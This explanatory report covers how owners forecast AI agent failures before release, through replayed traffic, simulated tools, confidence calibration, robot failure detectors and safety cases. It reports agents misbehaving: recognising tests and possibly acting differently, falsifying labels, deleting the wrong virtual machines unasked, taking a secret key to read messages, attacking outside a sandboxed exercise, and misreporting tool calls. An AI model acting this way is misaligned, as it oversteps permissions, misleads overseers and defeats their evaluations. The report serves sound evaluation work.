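Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 live conversations and found no new behaviours. They assumed that they would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of about 3 in 100,000 would occur about 20 times in a sample of this size, and fewer than ten times in only about one sample in 200. The audit could therefore rule out new behaviours at least that common only if the assumption holds, and nobody has tested that assumption on a range of unfamiliar behaviours.

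### Different customers or an unfaithful copy?

A forecast can be wrong because customers start sending different requests, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after release by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations:

F/A = (F/S) × (S/A)

- F is the forecast, from the new model on the old model's conversations.
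- S is the rate from the new model replayed on its own conversations.
- A is the actual rate in live use.

F and S use the same model and environment, so F/S measures the effect of the changed mix of conversations. S and A come from the same model and traffic, so S/A measures how unfaithful the environment is.

Suppose the airline forecasts 20 wrong refunds per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate is 100. After release, it replays the new agent on the new conversations and finds 25. The changed mix of conversations accounts for a factor of 1.25 (25/20), and the environment accounts for a factor of 4 (100/25). The airline should repair its replay software before addressing changes in what passengers ask. The two errors can also cancel each other. If one doubles the estimate and the other halves it, the forecast will match the actual rate, but the next forecast may be badly wrong.

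In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. A perfect environment would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging for owners, who can control their own software even though they can't control their customers.

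An owner can measure S/A before releasing anything by replaying its current agent on that agent's own traffic. In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, OpenAI did this with the previous model and found a median error of 1.5. OpenAI also reported a problem with the fifth step, which was that it had changed its simulation too much since publishing its GPT-5.5 forecasts to compare them fairly with what happened. An owner who improves its replay software should keep the old version until it has checked the old forecasts.

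The age of the conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They now think it might have been better to use only the most recent traffic. Last week's requests may be a poor guide for an airline if a storm has just closed an airport, so the airline could also replay a week from a previous storm.

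### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change what it does. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also used a monitor to check the reasoning the model wrote before replying during each run for any discussion of how it would be graded or overseen.

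| Source of the runs | Labelled as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deceptive scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs as tests in each of the six groups of traditional tests, including two that the table leaves out. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. The airline's test requests could contain similar clues, such as a passenger called Test User or a booking made one minute before the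 complaint.

#### What a passed test then means

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the failure rate that the owner measures is a mixture:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

The measured failure rate depends on a, the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test. Suppose a refund agent breaks the airline's policy in 10% of ordinary requests, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 tests will show no failures. If it recognises only 5%, as the labelling of replayed conversations would suggest, the measured rate is 9.5%.

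More tests of the same kind would not help, because each would contain the same clues that it is a test, just as every CoinRun level has the coin at the end. The airline would have good evidence that the agent can follow its policy, but not that it will do so for customers.

The 99% overstates the problem. It comes from asking GPT-5.2 to label the runs, which doesn't show that the model was considering whether it was being tested while it worked. In 26.8% of runs in the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation. With that value for a, the airline would measure a failure rate of 7.3%, which 300 tests would easily reveal. The true share may lie between the two figures, because a model can pick up on a clue without writing about it. A model that recognises a test also doesn't always change its behaviour.

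Newer models more often mention that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. At one effort setting, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo had three days for its tests and considers such low rates weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

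### Replaying an agent that uses tools

The results an agent gets from its tools depend on data outside the conversation, which may have changed by the time the conversation is replayed. For example, when an airline's old refund agent looked up a booking last month, the passenger had not yet received any money. If the airline replays that request on its live system today, the new agent will see the updated booking and might pay the refund a second time. Rebuilding last month's system exactly may be impossible, and using the live one could cause the harm that the airline wants to predict.

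Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools, writing a response to each command the agent issued. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to an agent.

- The original run, so that it can give the same answer when the new agent makes the same call. This also reproduces temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
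- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run the agent's commands and report the real output.
- A database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

A judging model tested the simulation's realism by trying to tell the real continuation of a task from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

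That figure depends on the judge, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for the simulator and the judge. In OpenAI's later safety reports, with newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs passed as real 42% and 42.6% of the time.

A realistic response can also be wrong. If the airline's payment system rejects refunds above a certain amount and the simulator approves them, the run may look natural to a judge who doesn't know the rule. A better check is to compare the rates of misbehaviour in the replay with those in real runs. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates were similar.

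#### What replay found in newer agents

OpenAI has since used this method on two newer models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff use showed a similar-sized increase. In one real case, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it deleted three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

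OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to it, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 times. In one flagged run, which began with a request to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, without asking for permission.

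Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulated tools may have made the runs recognizable as tests, or Astra may be more prone to evaluation awareness than the other models. OpenAI could check which by measuring the same rate in Astra's live traffic.

This awareness probably doesn't explain Astra's better result. For it to explain the whole difference of 39 flags, Astra would have had to suppress severe misbehaviour in 39 of the roughly 5,200 runs where it mentioned a test. That is 0.75%, about 12 times its average rate. When OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

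Neither calculation accounts for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to detect.

### Replaying recorded tool outputs

A cheaper option is to save every tool response the old model received and play the responses back unchanged to the new one. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose this method, which they call mock replay, for agents that investigate computer faults. The owner compares what each model concluded at every step and whether they reached the same verdict. The replay makes no live calls, so it can't change anything in the real system. Vispute and Kadam had planned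 an evaluation on 50 past incidents but had not yet reported results.

Recorded responses are exact, which simulated ones may not be, but they cover only the calls the old agent made. Suppose the old refund agent looked up the booking and then paid the refund. The new one looks up the booking and then checks whether the passenger has already accepted a voucher, but the recording contains no response to that check. If the airline drops such runs, it will lose the ones where the new agent behaves most differently from the old one. It should count them and get the missing responses from a simulated tool or an isolated copy of its booking system.

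The airline should also record the calls independently of the agent. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching for data in Montreal when its command specified Ashburn. They suggest logging each command as it passes to the tool, in files that the agent can read but not change.

### Customers who can answer back

Replay tests a single reply or task, but a refund may take several messages, and a passenger's next message depends on what the agent has just written. A language model can play the customer in these conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer-service agents this way and simulates the responses of the tools that change customers' records.

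The researchers compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would reach a correlation that high about 13% of the time. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions. A simpler simulation, in which a language model played the customer without a structured plan, ranked the best version last.

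The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Bank staff who read a mixture of the two correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. An agent that does well with talkative simulated customers may still struggle with a real customer who writes only "refund??".

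Nubank uses the simulation to decide which versions to test in a live trial, and these errors matter less for that purpose. It tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use, and the engineers reduced these failures before any customer used it. In the live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

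The simulation never reached the bank's real back-end systems. Delays, lasting changes to records and side effects therefore stayed untested until the live trial.

### An owner with no customers yet

A new firm has no traffic to replay, but it could start with public conversations such as *WildChat* (2024), a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the actual rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Replaying the public conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

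Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The actual rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so even predictions this imprecise separate common problems from rare ones. Although the old conversations were with much earlier models, replaying them led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use.

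The predictions were much worse for agents. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds of those sampled contain at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only says hello.

A start-up that sells a refund agent could therefore use WildChat to compare the general behavior of two models, but it would need requests about refunds to estimate how often its agent will pay the wrong person. An airline that has never used an AI agent is better off, because it can replay the messages that passengers sent to its clerks. Some passengers may write differently to a machine, so the airline should repeat the test with passengers' messages to the agent once it has a few weeks of them.

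### Rare disasters and new abilities

A replay finds only failures that its sampled conversations trigger. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing a case. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and then correct for the oversampling, as a robot maker can simulate extra homes with unstable lamps. This would still require the owner to know which conversations are risky.

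Targeted tests can cover situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into another organisation's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

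More data of the same kind will not help predict how an agent will use a new ability. If the airline lets its agent book hotels for stranded passengers, last year's conversations will contain few requests for a room and no record of how the agent handled one. Customers may also change their requests once they learn what the agent can do. Williams and colleagues measured accuracy across successive versions of much the same product, and they warn against relying on that accuracy after a large change in what a model can do. The airline would have to write hotel requests itself, or get them from the staff who now arrange the rooms, and treat its forecasts about hotel bookings as guesses until real requests come in.

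## Will the agent notice when it is out of its depth?

The cleaning robot's maker expects about 1,300 of its customers' 5,000 daily runs to fail. If the robot fails silently, customers find out when they come home. If it stops and sends a message in nine out of ten failing runs, someone can free it or finish the floor, and 130 failures a day go unreported. The firm could then sell the robot to homes it would otherwise have to exclude. The airline benefits in the same way if its refund agent passes an unfamiliar hotel request to a clerk instead of booking the wrong room.

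### Accurate confidence can still be useless

The simplest warning sign is the agent's own low confidence. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, and it discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. For example, a refund agent that handles 80 of 100 requests correctly is well calibrated if its confidence averages 80%, and it discriminates well if it is more confident on those 80 requests than on the other 20.

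| Agent | Stated confidence | Requests | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 50% | 70 | 68 |
| B | 20% | 30 | 12 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help the airline's clerks choose which requests to take over. If they can take 30, they have to pick them at random, and A will get about 14 of the other 70 wrong. Agent B greatly underestimates its accuracy, but the clerks can take the 30 requests where it reports 20% confidence, and B will get only 2 of the other 70 wrong.

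To measure calibration, the owner groups tasks by stated confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. The error is 0 for A and 0.39 for B. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, which in this case is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for A and 0.875 for B.

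The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.26, so an airline that compared only Brier scores would choose A, whose confidence is no help to its clerks. The airline could correct B's calibration by reading its "50%" as 97% and its "20%" as 40%, which would lower its Brier score to 0.09, but no such relabelling can help A. The new labels depend on the requests used to calculate them and may be wrong for a different mix.

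### Does reliability rise with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues treat the accuracy of an agent's confidence as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with twelve scores.

| Dimension | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task five times and compare the results, the actions, their order and the cost |
| Robustness | Divide the success rate under tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions by the ordinary success rate |
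| Predictability | Calculate calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | Count the tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, and grade how severe each breach is |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions and uses only the Brier score for predictability. An owner who plans to send doubtful cases to a person should therefore look up discrimination separately.

The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reliability rose only slightly with success scores. The rise was moderate on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and barely visible on GAIA. Most models performed well when a fifth of tool calls failed or when data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more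 ways to attempt a task.

On τ-bench, recent models' confidence separated successes from failures better than older models' did, which is encouraging for the airline. But an owner has to check its answer key before judging an agent's confidence. Of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, such as wrong reference answers. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, predictability improved for almost every agent, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

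For a refund, a confidence rating after the task comes too late. The airline would have to ask for the rating before the agent pays, and measure how well ratings given at that point separate successes from failures. The agent will have seen less of the outcome by then.

### Correct answers with uninformative confidence

A very accurate agent can still be poor at recognising its mistakes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rerun the code behind published research and report a particular result. On CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 such tasks from computer science, medicine and social science, the best agent solved every task and the next four solved 97.4%.

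The researchers also built an out-of-distribution version with 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents each solved between 84.2% and 100% of them, so their skill seems to have carried over to new fields. But with so few tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

Five of the agents then repeated the v1.1 tasks five times each and rated their confidence. They succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average confidence was 32.1%. No agent's confidence appeared to predict which of its answers were right better than chance. The agents reported lower confidence when more of their commands had failed, but failed commands were unrelated to the final result. An airline that sent every case below 50% confidence to a clerk would probably send the clerk most of the agent's correct work.

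The evidence on discrimination is limited because the agents failed in only about 68 of 975 runs, or roughly 14 per agent. The study could therefore have missed a weak ability to recognise mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues also did not measure confidence on the out-of-distribution tasks, where an owner would most want to know whether confidence falls.

The agents' actions were a better guide to whether they had succeeded than their reports were. In a wider set of runs with several models and scaffolds, agents that repaired a fault in the original code succeeded in 95.2% of 269 cases. Agents that wrote their own version instead succeeded in 67.8% of 59 cases. A person who reviewed only the rewrites would have checked 18% of the work and seen 19 of the 32 failures. The gap in success rates was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches. The airline could likewise hold for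 review any refund for which the agent has departed from the normal procedure.

Some failures leave no such trace. Of 56 failures that the researchers classified, 14 involved an agent running out of time after repeated unsuccessful repairs, which simple monitoring software could detect. But in 18 others, the agent calculated the wrong quantity or made a mistake in calculating the right one. Somebody has to check the answer to catch those errors.

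### Can an agent tell whether its work will hold up?

An engineer who designs something has to judge whether it will work in conditions that nobody has tried. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement with 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. The agents could usually test their work on cases they were given, but the researchers scored it on hidden cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%, where 100% is roughly the best result thought attainable.

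On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both the provided and the hidden cases, the models' work scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden ones. After each run, the researchers gave the model its log and asked it to forecast its hidden score. The forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The models predicted a drop from provided to hidden cases, but of only 5.5 points. Each model also gave a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges did so in only 55% of runs.

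The models were better at telling which of their attempts was best. Submitting the attempt that scored highest on the provided cases gained 6.4 points over submitting a random one, about half the gain from always choosing the best one. An owner can therefore let an agent choose between its own versions, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether the chosen version is good enough to use.

The drop averaged about 11 points where the hidden and provided cases came from the same source and 24 where the researchers had deliberately made them different. In one task, the agents had to detect faults in unfamiliar machines from their vibrations. Every solution scored perfectly on the provided data, so the agents could not tell from it that their solutions would do worse on the new machines, where scores fell by 67 points.

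Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour to work on finished solutions to two tasks, and told some of them to validate every change. Those agents kept their original work more often, but scored no better than agents without the instruction. In about half of all runs, the agent had mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, yet the forecasts for those runs were as overoptimistic as the others. An owner who reads such a warning therefore can't assume that the agent has allowed for the risk.

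The OWE-Bench forecasts were 21 points too high, whereas confidence on CORE-Bench was 61 points too low. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because agents solve nearly all of CORE-Bench, while Cole and colleagues rejected tasks for OWE-Bench that leading agents did well on. An owner cannot use the error measured on another benchmark to correct its own agent's confidence. It has to compare that confidence with the agent's results in held-out settings.

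### Alarms for robots

A robot's control model usually doesn't output its confidence in words. Robot makers can instead use a run-time failure detector, software that monitors the robot during a task and raises an alarm when the robot appears to be failing. Agia developed one called Sentinel, which combines two detectors.

The first looks for erratic behaviour. Many control models plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. When the robot is coping, the overlapping parts usually agree. The detector adds up the disagreement:

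score at time t = Σ D(previous plan, new plan)

The sum covers every new plan so far, and D measures the difference over the movements both plans contain. A robot may have two good ways around an obstacle, so two plans could differ even when nothing is wrong. The detector therefore samples many plans each time and compares the whole sets.

To set the alarm threshold, the tester records successful runs, calculates each run's final score, and picks the value that 95% of those scores fall below. Agia used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real task.

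A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. In a simulated test where most failures were of this kind, the first detector caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also gives a vision-language model the task, the time limit and video of the run, and asks it whether the robot is making progress. Together the two detectors caught 93% of failures, and the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. When a real robot had to push a chair into place, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

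A detector should raise an alarm when the robot is failing, not just because its surroundings are unfamiliar. In another simulated task, Agia changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, and they succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how unusual the camera images looked raised an alarm in all of the successful runs. Three versions of the plan-comparison detector raised an alarm in only 3% to 15% of the successful runs. If the cleaning robot stopped whenever a room looked unfamiliar, it would stop in nearly every customer's home, including those it could clean.

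### Why the threshold may fail in a customer's home

The firm can limit false alarms by setting the threshold at the highest score from M successful calibration runs. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, each of the M + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(M + 1). With 10 calibration runs the limit is about 9%, and 19 runs bring it down to 5%.

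The argument holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states this assumption for a similar detector. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changing surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors all violate it once a robot is in use.

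Suppose the cleaning robot's scores in successful test-room runs follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 sets off false alarms in 5% of these runs. If dim light makes the robot hesitate a little, so that successful runs average 12, the same threshold sets off false alarms in 26% of them, and customers might switch the alarm off.

The calibration runs were all successes, so they put no limit on missed failures, even in the test room. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would need failed runs as well. To limit false alarms in new homes, the firm would also have to take its 19 calibration runs from 19 randomly chosen homes.

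The firm can also include altered conditions in the calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started with a detector that predicts failure from the control model's internal activity, then added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train it and set its threshold. They tested it on a real robot arm under larger changes, including new tasks and different lighting.

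Each detector was given an F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The extra runs raised the average F1 score across nine alarm settings from 0.41 to 0.54 for one control model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. But because the robot failed more than half the time, an alarm that sounded in every run would have scored 0.73 for the first model and 0.77 for the second. The first model's improved detector therefore still scored worse than a constant alarm. An owner should always make this comparison, since a high score may only reflect how often the robot fails.

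### Readable descriptions of what an agent can do

An alarm sounds only after the robot has started a task. A description of the conditions a task requires could keep the robot from starting one it can't finish. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents a method that learns such descriptions by testing an agent, without looking inside it.

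In their example, a café robot accepts the instruction to pick up an item. The learned description would list four conditions: the arm is empty, the battery has charge, the robot is at the right location, and the item is there too. It would also list the possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the robot picks up the item, a 20% chance that its battery runs out, and a 10% chance that nothing changes.

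The tester supplies the names of the agent's capabilities and a list of yes-or-no facts that software can check. For each capability and fact, the method starts with three possibilities: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it doesn't matter. It then plans a test whose result would differ between two of these possibilities. For example, if the robot can pick up a can while holding a plate, its arm doesn't have to be empty. Each test rules out at least one possibility, and repeated runs give the probability of each outcome.

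Verma and colleagues tried the method on five simulated agents, including a warehouse robot and a lift controller. It learned accurate descriptions from settings with at most seven objects, and these stayed accurate in settings with more objects. On the four agents where they could compare it with an existing method, it matched one version of that method with at most 4% as many samples.

The description provably converges on the correct one, but only under strong assumptions. The list must contain every relevant fact, and the tester must be able to observe all of them. If nobody lists lighting, the cleaning robot's description can't include "the lamp is on" as a condition. The conditions must also all apply together, so the format can't express that a rug causes trouble only in a cluttered room.

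Related methods relax some of these requirements. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) identifies both the capabilities and their conditions, for agents whose actions have predictable results. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) generate the test tasks with a search method from game-playing programs. They aim to cover a wider range of agents, including those built on large general-purpose models.

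### Testing whether the agent stops

An owner can directly test whether the agent stops when it should, using some scenarios it should be able to finish and others it shouldn't attempt. For the refund agent, the scenarios it shouldn't attempt could include a missing booking record, a refund above its authority and a payment tool that keeps returning errors. Each run then has one of four results.

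| | The agent continues | The agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| It can do the task | Useful work | False alarm |
| It cannot do the task | Silent failure | Justified handover |

Some runs are hard to assign to a row, because a robot that stops on a rug might have freed itself a moment later. Where it is safe, the owner can run the same scenario several times with the stopping mechanism off to see how often the agent fails. The scenarios should also include features that weren't used to set the threshold.

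The owner needs to report the time to detection together with the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs interrupted. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out, a detector can get a fast detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run. Sentinel took an average of 9.6 seconds to detect failures with the chair. That may be soon enough when a robot is stuck on a rug, but not when it is about to knock over a lamp.

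False alarms matter most when the failure is rare. If the robot knocks over a lamp in 0.1% of runs, customers will have about five such accidents a day. A detector that interrupts 5% of harmless runs would raise about 250 false alarms a day, so even if it caught every accident, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The firm might accept that if each alarm only slows the robot, but not if each one requires sending an engineer.

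An instruction to ask for help also needs testing. In a separate experiment, Nadgir and colleagues told an agent to stop and consult a person if it could not solve a problem after two or three attempts. It completed 19 of 25 sessions alone. In one of the other six, it spent a long time on the wrong approach before asking, and in another it made major errors that the person had to correct. The owner should record how long the agent keeps trying after it should have stopped.

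Stopping is safe only if the agent leaves things in a safe state and somebody can take over. The cleaning robot shouldn't block a doorway, and the refund agent shouldn't leave a booking cancelled but not refunded. The people who take over in the test should be like those who will do so after release, because an engineer who built the robot may free it in seconds when a customer could not. They should also have only the information they would have in real use, which is the agent's notes for a clerk and the message on a phone for a householder.

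## What should the release decision rest on?

The cleaning robot's maker has a forecast of 74% success in customers' homes, a record of 300 runs without serious damage, and no results for dim light. This evidence justifies a release only if it meets the firm's requirements. The firm should set those requirements before it sees any results, because a firm that hoped for 90% and sees 74% can easily persuade itself that 70% was always enough. A requirement set in advance that the evidence must meet before release is called an acceptance criterion.

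Suppose the firm wrote down four criteria before its first test run.

| Criterion | Evidence so far | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of at least 90% success across customers' homes | 74% | No |
| With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of homes contain something that regularly leads to serious damage | An upper bound of 26%, from ten rooms | No |
| The robot reports at least nine in ten of its failures | No results | No |
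| The tests include every condition in the stated domain | No runs in dim light | No |

The last two rows count as failures, even though the robot hasn't done badly on either, because otherwise the firm could meet a criterion by never testing the robot against it.

### Release, narrow, redesign or wait

The firm can't release the robot as it stands, but it could narrow the domain to well-lit homes with hard floors. The robot succeeded in 95% of its runs there, which meets the first criterion. If lighting is unrelated to floor type, about 26% of customers (0.4 × 0.65), or 1,300 of the 5,000, have such homes.

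Narrowing the domain to homes with hard floors does not help the firm meet the damage criterion. Only eight of the ten test rooms had hard floors, so the upper bound on the share of homes with damage rises from 26% to 31%. The firm still has to test in about 59 randomly chosen homes with hard floors.

A narrower domain also needs enforcement. The software could prevent the robot from starting in the dark, or make it turn back when its wheels meet a rug. A sentence in the manual is much weaker, because customers can ignore it.

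Redesign makes sense when one feature causes most of the failures, as rugs do here. But the old test results apply only to the old design. If the engineers fit bigger wheels, they have to repeat the tests on hard floors as well, in case the new wheels make the robot get stuck under furniture.

The firm could also wait and test more. A test is worth waiting for if its result could change the decision. A week of runs in dark rooms could settle whether the firm can also sell to customers with hard floors and dim light, who make up another 14% (0.4 × 0.35). Another week in the same eight hard-floored rooms would probably not change the decision.

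### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes how the company Waymo builds one for its driverless taxis. The writer of the case starts with a broad claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each.

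For the cleaning robot, the broad claim might be that it rarely causes serious damage in well-lit homes with hard floors. That depends on at least three smaller claims: the test homes resemble customers' homes, the inspectors waited long enough to notice a slow leak, and the firm is selling the same version that it tested. The 300 runs without damage don't establish any of these. Writing the argument down forces the firm to notice these gaps and lets a reviewer challenge each claim separately.

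The main danger with a safety case is that its writer looks only for evidence that supports it. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who develop and run the tests, and an independent internal reviewer checks the case for bias. A small robot firm may not have enough staff for that, but it could ask an outside engineer to spend a few days trying to refute the case.

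### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published the fullest account of how a company decides that an agent is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria for this decision.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
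| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the check attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
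| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, graded by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending the service |

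Some of these measure how the car drives, and others measure whether staff have finished their work. The reference driver for collision avoidance is a model of an unimpaired person who is always watching the conflict, a higher standard than the average motorist. The collision forecast combines actual crashes and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out.

As part of the high severity assessment, Waymo tracks how often it discovers new kinds of dangerous scenario. Any owner can turn such a log into a rough estimate of what it hasn't seen yet, using the Good–Turing formula from statistics:

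chance that the next entry is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total entries

If a firm has logged 200 dangerous situations, and six kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 3%. This estimate holds only if the next situation comes from the same places as the earlier ones, so it does not apply to a city where the firm has never driven.

#### Who decides, and what they decide

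At Waymo, the specialist in charge of each method proposes targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves them before each evaluation. The same three tiers then assess the results. Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets, because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo checks, but not how well a car must perform to meet the targets.

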